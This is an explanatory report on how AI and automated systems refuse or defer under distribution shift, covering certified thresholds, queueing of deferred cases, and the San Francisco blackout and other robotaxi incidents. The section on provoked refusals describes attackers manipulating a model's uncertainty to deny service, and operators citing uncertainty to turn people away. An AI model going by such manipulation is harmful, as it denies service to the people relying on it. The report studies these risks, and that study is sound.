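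Rabanser and Papernot tested how the gap responds to shift using CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs that other researchers had deliberately damaged. The damage comes in 15 kinds, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. They mixed all 15 kinds at each severity and measured accuracy at every level of coverage. As the damage increased, accuracy fell further below the ideal. The ideal itself falls as the model makes more errors, so the widening gap reflects more than lower accuracy. The model's refusals no longer separated the easy images from the hard ones.

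Rabanser and Papernot's second dataset, Camelyon17, has a more natural shift. The model learns to detect cancer in tissue images from one group of hospitals, and the test images come from a different hospital system. The shift widened the gap here too. They show both results as curves without giving the size of the gap, so the experiments establish the direction of the effect better than its scale.

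They do give figures for a related problem, ambiguous questions. They tested Gemma 3, Google's 4-billion-parameter language model, on a large set of exam questions and averaged the gap over all levels of coverage. The average was 0.018 for the least ambiguous quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the most ambiguous quarter, more than 17 times as large. An emergency can bring more ambiguous cases as well as unfamiliar ones, though this experiment did not test distribution shift.

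### Certified thresholds under shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on cases unlike those in the calibration set. The guarantee does not cover such cases. The language models in the study chose from a fixed list of options, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. The researchers built ten shifted environments, with unfamiliar subjects, a different mix of correct answers, requests that fitted none of the options, or altered lists of options. The target was a selective risk of at most 10 percent.

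In one environment, the researchers had removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. In the other nine, they counted how often each method exceeded the target. They trained two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times each, which made 27 tests per model.

| Method | Smaller model: tests over target | Smaller model: coverage | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: coverage |
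|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |

A conformal prediction set is a list of options that should include the right one with a chosen probability. The system answers only when the list has a single entry. The guarantee does not limit errors among the answers given, which helps explain why many tests exceeded the target. The learned score comes from a small separate model that predicts errors from several signals, including the top-class probability, the lead over the second option and the number of options. The full system adds more signals and a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but these additions helped little.

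The learned score kept errors down mainly by refusing more. With the larger model, refusals rose from 11 percent of cases in normal conditions to 44 percent under shift. That average covers very different results. In one run, the larger model still answered 93 percent of cases when only the mix of news topics changed, but it answered none of the messages from bank customers or requests to a virtual assistant.

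The model's accuracy on the assistant requests was about 86 percent. With a perfect ranking, it could have met the 10 percent target by refusing only about 4 percent of them. With the same threshold, the same model answered two thirds of the exam questions and got 16 percent of those wrong. It therefore refused many cases it would have got right and made too many errors when it did act.

The full system also monitors for signs that conditions have changed. After an alarm, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on normal data and the other on two practice datasets, so an alarm never loosens the threshold. On the exam questions, the larger model's coverage fell from 66.5 to 59.3 percent and its selective risk fell from 16 to 12.5 percent, still above the target. On the assistant requests, the smaller model's coverage fell from 14 to 5 percent, but its selective risk rose from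 7.2 to 8.6 percent.

If no threshold passes certification, the system refuses everything. With a 5 percent target, this happened in five of six runs, even on normal inputs. The full system then had no tests over the target, but Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous because the system answered almost nothing. They recommend always reporting coverage together with the number of tests over the target.

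A rule that only tightens can conflict with Chow's rule. An alarm is a good reason to trust the scores less, but the event that triggered it may also make refusals more harmful, as the flu epidemic did at the hospital. SHIFT-JEV's target doesn't account for that harm.

A system can start answering again once it has labelled examples from the new conditions. After the larger model was trained on 300 assistant requests and the researchers certified a new threshold on 160 more, it answered 67 percent of requests with a selective risk of 3.5 percent. Training raised its accuracy on the bank messages to 68 percent, but it still refused them all. In a real emergency, people would have to collect and label such examples while the system was refusing.

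These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the 27 tests reuse the same cases across training runs. The counts are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a deployed system would exceed its target.

### The Flash Crash

The robots in the storm do not affect one another's confidence, but in other systems each stop makes conditions worse for the units still running. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents the findings of a joint investigation by the CFTC and the SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

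That afternoon, a large trader was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the passages quoted by the London School of Economics, the algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Trading volume, like a confidence score, became unreliable when conditions changed. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but the regulators concluded that it is an unreliable sign in a volatile market.

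Buyers were disappearing during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell use automated systems that pause when prices move too far or the data look wrong. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how these firms held back when their systems' safety thresholds tripped. They also had good reason to doubt the data. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) recounts that, from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes.

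By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading that day, cites regulators' figures showing that offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

Each pause protected the firm that made it, but the market's fallback was very poor. When the usual buyers and sellers withdraw, orders can go through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. Some shares changed hands for less than a penny and others for $100,000. About 8,000 securities fell 5 to 15 percent.

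Another automatic stop helped end the fall in futures. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted all trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 they were close to their earlier level. The exchange's halt stopped buying and selling together, whereas the firms' pauses had removed buyers while selling continued. The halt did not cover individual shares, which still had few buyers after the futures had begun to recover.

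The trading firms ran separate systems, but many still withdrew together during the crash because they were all watching the same market. Giving every robot a different model would likewise help little if a storm lowered every model's confidence. The crash is not direct evidence about learned confidence scores, because the traders' checks were mostly fixed limits on prices and data. No one can say how much of the fall came from the pauses and how much from the selling.

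### Provoked refusals

If a system stops when its confidence is low, anyone who can lower its confidence can stop it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's 2025 doctoral thesis, shows that people can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. An operator who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss the attack. Such an attack is an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call "unauthorized denial of use".

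The operator may also misuse refusal. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could cite a model's uncertainty to justify turning away people it would rather not serve. As a defence, Rabanser combines calibration audits with a way to prove that the answers came from the audited model. In such an audit, unusually low confidence on cases the model gets right is a warning sign.

An outside attack does more damage when many units share a model, because one disturbance can affect them all. A system that requires more confidence before acting after every alarm may add to the disruption, whether the alarm is real, false or deliberately triggered. An operator may at first be unable to tell an attack from a storm, and in both cases a person or another system still has to do the refused work.

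## What happens when refused cases outnumber the people who handle them

Refused cases usually go to a small team of people. Whether the team keeps up depends on the arrival rate (cases reaching the team per minute) and the service rate (cases one person can finish per minute). Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the whole team's capacity. The backlog is the number of cases still waiting.

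Even a team with spare capacity can have a backlog, because cases arrive irregularly. Suppose one person needs *s* minutes per case on average, and λ cases arrive per minute at random. Let *W* be the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. On average, λ*W* cases are then waiting or in progress. A new case has to wait for those and then needs *s* minutes of its own, so *W* = λ*Ws* + *s*. The product λ*s* is the utilisation, *ρ*. Solving for *W* and subtracting the case's own *s* minutes gives the average wait:

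*sρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

This formula assumes that handling times vary enough that a case already in progress needs another *s* minutes on average. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table uses this formula for one person who needs 30 seconds per case, and the standard multi-server formula for a team of 70 who share one queue.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one person | Average wait, team of 70 |
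|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Over 100% | Grows until the overload ends | Grows until the overload ends |

In a large team somebody is nearly always free, so waits stay short until the team is almost fully occupied. This is efficient, but a manager who watches only waiting times gets little warning of overload. Raising utilisation from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the average wait by eight, and slightly more work than that leaves the team unable to catch up.

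### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

The robotaxi company Waymo employs remote assistance agents, who respond to requests from its cars but do not drive them. An agent supplies a fact or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to use it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

Waymo does not publish how many requests its agents handle, so the request rates and handling time below are assumptions. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, or one per vehicle every 43 minutes, half the agents are free. At 210 a minute, or one per vehicle every 14 minutes, the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes for an agent.

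The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 70 a minute, the team needs another ten minutes to clear the backlog. An operator whose agents were 90 percent busy in calm conditions would have spare capacity for only 14 requests a minute and would need 50 minutes.

These results depend heavily on the handling time. At 15 seconds per request, the team could absorb the surge with no backlog. If the surge brought harder questions that took 45 seconds each, a request arriving after ten minutes would wait 12.5 minutes instead of five.

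Waiting vehicles can also cause new requests, because other cars may ask for help getting around a car stopped in a lane. Suppose that, on balance, every ten minutes of waiting by one vehicle produces one extra request. The backlog after ten minutes of surge is then about 1,200 instead of 700. When the original trigger ends, ordinary requests drop to 70 a minute, but the waiting vehicles generate another 120. The total of 190 exceeds the team's capacity of 140, so the backlog keeps growing. In this example, this happens whenever the backlog has passed 700, which takes about seven minutes of surge. The backlog from a shorter surge clears by itself, but a longer surge requires extra staff or some way to cut off the new requests. A backlog of requests built up at Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

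### Requests that arrive together

The formula for waiting times assumed that requests arrive independently, and a big team's advantage depends on that assumption. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studied remote support centres that receive work in large batches. In its model, the queue jumps when a batch arrives and shrinks between batches.

Requests that arrive in batches can cause long waits even when utilisation is low. Suppose the same average of 70 requests a minute arrives as 700 at once every ten minutes. The 70 agents handle each batch in ten rounds of 30 seconds, so the average wait is 2 minutes 15 seconds and the longest is 4.5 minutes, although utilisation is only 50 percent. The waits are the same for a fleet ten times the size, with ten times the agents and batches ten times as large.

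Daw and colleagues studied batches for a different reason. In one scheme they describe, a car that expects trouble ahead sends its situation to the centre, which simulates many possible futures and asks a different person what to do in each. Giving the same scenario to several people can make the answers more accurate, but it also uses up capacity. If three people had to answer every request in the Waymo example, the centre could handle only 47 a minute, fewer than the 70 assumed for a calm day. Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote centres are substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, which is plausible because a safety driver is occupied even when the car needs no help.

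### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff intervene, where they work and how long communication takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that every company refused to say how often its vehicles need help.

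Nobody outside the companies can calculate utilisation without the arrival rate of requests. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to ensure adequate staffing, but it treats the numbers and its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential. The published totals imply about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. May Mobility argued that its figures would mislead because its technology is changing quickly and companies do not measure requests in a standard way. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by a single number, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures from a regulator checking whether one company has enough staff.

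The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 in the other direction. Zoox's worst case was 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no federal standard limits latency, so each company sets its own limit.

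Latency matters a great deal when someone steers a car remotely, but for a stopped car awaiting advice, the wait for a free agent can matter far more. The five-minute wait in the example is 1,200 times Waymo's longer latency figure. Senator Markey asked Waymo for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to respond. Waymo answered that the average time to receive advice is "a matter of seconds", and the senator's report contains no figure for waits when all agents are busy.

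According to Waymo's letter, in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem itself before an agent answers, so many requests leave the queue without using staff time. If each waiting request in the example had a steady chance of being resolved this way, after two minutes on average, the backlog would level off at 140 instead of growing. It is unclear whether cars can still do this in the conditions that caused the surge. If thousands of cars request help because of the same dark traffic lights, few may be able to resolve the problem themselves.

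On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from a refusal. If refused cases join a queue, the loss from a refusal depends on how long the queue is, and each new case delays those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral rule that takes this into account.

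In each round of their model, a language model may receive a question, to which it gives an answer and a confidence level. The system then either releases the answer or defers the question to human experts, depending on the current backlog and the confidence level of the new answer. The system incurs a holding cost for each question in the queue in each round, a review cost for each deferral, and an error cost for each wrong answer released.

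The system should defer only if the expected error cost is greater than the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. In the notation of Chow's rule, with *E* for the cost of an error and *M(b)* for the marginal cost of deferral when *b* questions are waiting, the system releases the answer if its probability of being right is at least

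1 − *M(b)*/*E*.

The fixed refusal cost *S* has become *M(b)*, which rises with the backlog, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

The penalties in their main experiments show how fast the threshold falls as the queue grows. An error carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a question in 35 percent of rounds. For the last question of a run, which can't delay any later ones, deferral behind *b* others adds an average of (*b* + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds of waiting. With an empty queue, *M* is therefore about 0.31, and the system defers any answer less than 69 percent likely to be right. The threshold is 52 percent with two questions waiting, 35 percent with four and 9 percent with seven. Earlier in a run, the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferral may also delay later questions.

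The system must also estimate how often answers at each confidence level are right, but it gets evidence only from the questions it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. If it relies too heavily on early results, a few lucky answers can make it stop deferring at some level, and it then gets no more evidence about that level. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

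The tests covered two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with three small language models. The measure was regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal rule that already knows the accuracy at each confidence level. In eight of the nine combinations, methods that ignored the queue had between 24 and 450 times the regret of the best queue-aware version. The exception was a model that got about 95 percent of its school mathematics problems right and so rarely needed an expert. In a further test on the medical questions, with experts who finished a case in only 20 percent of rounds, the queue was full 41 to 56 percent of the time under the methods that ignored it. When experts always finished within the round, no queue formed, so knowing its length brought no advantage.

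Low regret does not mean few errors, however. An artificial test with known accuracies shows how much the queue-aware system still depended on the speed of its experts:

| Chance that an expert finishes a case in a round | Average threshold for releasing an answer | Share of questions answered correctly | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 77% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 57% | 89% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 76% | 96% | 0.37 |
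| 100% | 88% | 99% | 0 |

Without experts, the model would have answered 68 percent of questions correctly. When the experts were slow, the system kept its average backlog below one question by releasing many answers that it would otherwise have checked. An operator who looked only at the queue would not have noticed the problem.

Content moderation poses a similar problem. A platform's software decides whether to keep each new post and whether to send it to a human reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Their rule sends a post for review if the loss a review could prevent is greater than the loss from delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

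Unlike Saketos and colleagues, they let the arrival rate and the number of reviewers change over time, and the platform doesn't need to know either in advance. In one simulation, capacity dropped by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time. The rule stayed close to the benchmark throughout, while five others that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing but not to the actual backlog, which suggests that a good forecast of the workload isn't enough without also tracking the queue.

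Unlike a deferred question, a post awaiting review provisionally stays up or comes down. The harm from delay therefore depends on whether the software's provisional decision was wrong, and it ends when people stop viewing the post. A stopped car has no such provisional decision and keeps blocking the road.

### The same rule in a surge

In their model, Saketos and colleagues assume that every question is drawn independently from the same mix and that accuracy at each confidence level is fixed. A surge violates both assumptions, because doubtful cases arrive together and answers with a given confidence score may be right less often than before.

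Suppose that answers at one confidence level are normally right 80 percent of the time but only 30 percent of the time in a storm. With two questions waiting and the costs above, the threshold is 52 percent. The system should defer these answers during a storm, but it will release them because it still uses the 80 percent estimate. Expert reviews would provide the evidence to correct that estimate, but they are still waiting in the queue. Lykouris and Weng's rule handles changing workloads better, but it also assumes that the harmfulness of each type of post follows a stable pattern.

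Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right. If experts are right with probability *r*, the threshold becomes *r* − *M(b)*/*E*, just as Chow's rule changed for a fallible radiologist. When experts are right 90 percent of the time, every threshold falls by ten percentage points, and it falls further when they make more mistakes because they are hurried. Remote agents make mistakes too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

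The most consequential assumption in the main experiments is that when the queue reaches its limit of eight questions, the system must release the AI's answer, however doubtful. A fail-closed system therefore becomes fail-open once the queue is full. The queue-aware rule seldom fills the queue, because it stops deferring most answers earlier, but the effect is similar because it releases answers when the queue is busy that it would otherwise have held back.

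For a homework question this may be reasonable, since a doubtful answer can be better than none. If a car is unsure whether a junction is clear, acting on the doubtful answer means driving into it. Such a system needs a third option, a local fallback that requires no person. If the fallback has an expected loss of *F*, the system should choose the option with the lowest value among the expected loss from error, *M(b)* and *F*. In a surge *M(b)* keeps rising, but the expected loss per case stays at or below *F* as long as the fallback still works.

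### Ways to keep up

The most direct remedy is spare staff. To handle 210 requests a minute at 30 seconds each, an operator needs at least 105 agents, two thirds of whom would be idle at 70 requests a minute. A surge to 700 would require 350. Having several centres helps if one fails, and Waymo says in its letter that it automatically moves work to another centre when this happens. The centres can also share the requests from a surge confined to one city, if agents elsewhere have time.

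Zoox also tracks how busy its staff are in real time. In its letter, Zoox says it will add staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. Withdrawing cars from service prevents future requests, but staff must still respond to the cars already stuck.

Triage, or taking the most urgent cases first, changes who waits but adds no capacity. If 21 of the 210 requests a minute are urgent and agents take those first, the urgent ones hardly wait. The backlog still grows by 70 a minute, and after ten minutes a new non-urgent request waits almost six minutes instead of five. This is a good trade if the system can identify urgent requests, but less so if only certain staff may handle them, because queues form sooner with small teams. At 90 percent utilisation, requests would wait an average of 20 seconds for a team of ten specialists and about one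 second for the team of 70. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex events for a specialist team of this kind.

When many cars refuse for the same reason, they sometimes need an answer to the same question, such as whether a road is closed, and one agent can answer for all of them. In the example, the surge adds 140 requests a minute to the usual 70, and the team has capacity for only 70 more, so shared answers would have to resolve at least half of the extra requests to stop the backlog from growing. A mistake in a shared answer would reach every car at once, so this remedy can itself create a common-cause failure. Shared answers suit facts that are the same for every car, but whether a particular junction is clear has to be checked on the spot.

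Of these remedies, only a local fallback grows in capacity with the fleet, because every vehicle carries its own. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if no specialist responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck will perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies describe similar designs. Markey's office objects that a vehicle that needs guidance to get out of danger may not be able to reach a minimal risk condition without it.

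A vehicle that has pulled over no longer needs an answer within seconds, but it may need a visit. Motional says it may send field staff when remote help cannot resolve a situation. Those visits form another, much slower queue. If 700 vehicles each needed a half-hour visit, including travel, 20 crews would take 17.5 hours to complete them all.

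## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic, and the rules that followed

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. At some dark signals the software also defers to a remote agent, who must confirm that crossing is safe. The car has no local fallback except to wait at the junction until the agent replies.

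Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues the permits for carrying passengers, give the fullest account of the day. In the first, dated 30 January, Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions about the outage. The second, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), came two weeks later. The city's transport agency wrote it with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

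| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. For some hours the cars have no notable difficulty. | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. | Around this time, emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
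| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down. | |
| 5:14 p.m. | | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | | Staff ask the hotline to move the car. |
| 5:32 p.m. | | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. |
| 5:43 p.m. | | A Waymo car is blocking another fire crew. A dispatcher calls the hotline and is still on hold at 5:53. |
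| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back. | Staff call again about the ambulance, to ask when a field team will arrive. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | | Reports about robotaxis reach their peak. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or nearly two per vehicle. The commission uses that term for stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals in its account of a public hearing in March. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

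The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. About a fifth of the 42 reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven, a stationary Waymo car blocked a city bus or tram, and one of those buses or trams ran 41 minutes late.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. This is the clearest case of a stopped car delaying urgent help, though SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient, so the harm is unknown. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, emergency operators handled 3,978 calls instead of the usual 2,785, and the fire department handled 801 instead of 507.

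The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when there was no blackout. Dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### Where the accounts differ

Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 p.m., but the car at the substation was blocking a fire crew more than two and a half hours earlier. Both accounts can be true, because one blocked crew would barely show up in fleet-wide figures. Still, the earlier incident means that the surge in requests cannot explain every blockage that day.

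The two busiest hours for reports came just after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Some callers may have been reporting cars that had stopped earlier. Cars already out also still had to drive to a parking place or depot, probably through more dark junctions, and could need an agent's confirmation on the way.

The city documented at least four cases of first responders moving a car themselves, while Waymo knew of two. The gap between the city's 42 incidents and Waymo's 1,593 stops is much larger, but these counts measure different things. The city counted an incident only if somebody reported it and gave a location, and staff were too busy to write down everything they saw. Waymo's count comes from its fleet's logs and includes two-minute waits that nobody would report.

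The 96 percent figure also doesn't account for how long each car was stopped, so a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after fifty. If every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the stops would have totaled 53 hours, and the true total could be many times that. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

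### What the figures cannot settle

Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the stops were due to dark signals. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published days after the outage, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every stoppage event had happened at one of these crossings, about 23 percent of the crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The real share could be much lower, because the stops also include cars caught in congestion, held up at a merge or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help.

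The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark signal. Waymo introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment, when fewer cars were sending them. It found the practice effective in smaller outages, but conceded after this one that it needed refining for the fleet's current size.

It is also unknown how much congestion the outage would have caused by itself. The city had advised residents to stay at home, police were directing traffic by hand, and human drivers were queuing at the same junctions. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the outage are difficult to separate from those of the stranded cars. Comparing the time and place of each stop with the traffic around it would reduce the uncertainty. The commission receives detailed reports on stoppages, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. Even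 with those records, an estimate would need a model of how traffic would have moved without the robotaxis.

Smith, a legal scholar, considers other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written mostly before Waymo published its explanation. The cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or the system for assigning requests might have handled an overload badly. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate case. Waymo's account confirms the overload but does not establish whether these other problems made it worse.

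Smith also asks whether pausing in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. Under the driving automation scale from SAE, an engineering society, a Level 4 vehicle must reach that condition without human help, while a Level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for advice by stopping in traffic where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. Without them, a company could meet the definition with a stop that traps an ambulance behind the car.

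### Waymo's changes

Waymo told the commission in January that it had made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. On 20 December, Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began, and an earlier warning could have shortened that delay. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars account for the outage and send fewer requests. It gave no figure for the reduction. At the March hearing, the company added that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to sort operational problems by urgency.

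Marking a region addresses the cause of the surge in requests for remote help, whereas extra agents would only shorten the queue. But it is specific to one kind of emergency. Smith points out that if the outage had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help at all. The city is more worried about an earthquake, which could start fires and close evacuation routes while hundreds of cars need directions.

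### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and officers and Baidu staff went to the scene. In a statement the next day, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), police said more than 100 cars had stopped and, based on a preliminary investigation, attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction". They did not elaborate, and reported no injuries.

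According to press reports, one passenger read on the screen that the car had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, but staying inside was not clearly safe either.

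The police statement does not establish whether the cars had lost the ability to drive or a safeguard had stopped them. An AI-generated digest on Caixin's page attributes the stoppage to "safety stops" triggered by the suspected failure, but this is weak evidence, and the police did not confirm it. The remedy depends on the cause. If a safeguard stopped cars that could still steer and brake, Baidu could have them pull over or leave the ring road before stopping. Cars that had lost the ability to drive would need a separate backup system that survives the fault.

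In San Francisco, many cars sent requests for help because of the same condition in the street. The police account suggests that in Wuhan the shared cause was in Baidu's own system. Marking a blackout region would not help against a failure inside the system.

### Cruise and the pull-over manoeuvre

Pulling over can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after side impacts. So it started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

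The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled its software so that cars would remain stationary after some collisions. Staying in the lane would have been safer for the woman in San Francisco, whereas the passengers in Wuhan needed their cars to get out of the traffic. The right choice depends on what has just happened, and the software's information about that may be wrong after a fault or a crash.

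### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's cars have also driven on when they should have stopped, in one case because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then calculated that they were impeding it, and they set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the federal road safety agency NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 police citations but no collisions.

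In November 2025, Waymo deployed a correction that made its robotaxis prioritize staying stopped for a bus over moving out of its way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations that prompted the inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed the correction.

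On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped using fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Roadworks were the recurring problem on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began to return them on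 25 June.

These failures call for different remedies. When the software does not recognise a construction zone, its confidence may stay high, in which case a stricter confidence threshold would not help. It needs better recognition or a map that shows the closure. At the flood, the software detected the danger but responded too weakly, so a stricter rule for stopping could have helped. At the school buses, the cars stopped correctly, but a second rule then overrode the stop.

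### The November 2026 restrictions

The problem continued after the June update. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk. But on 9 November, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

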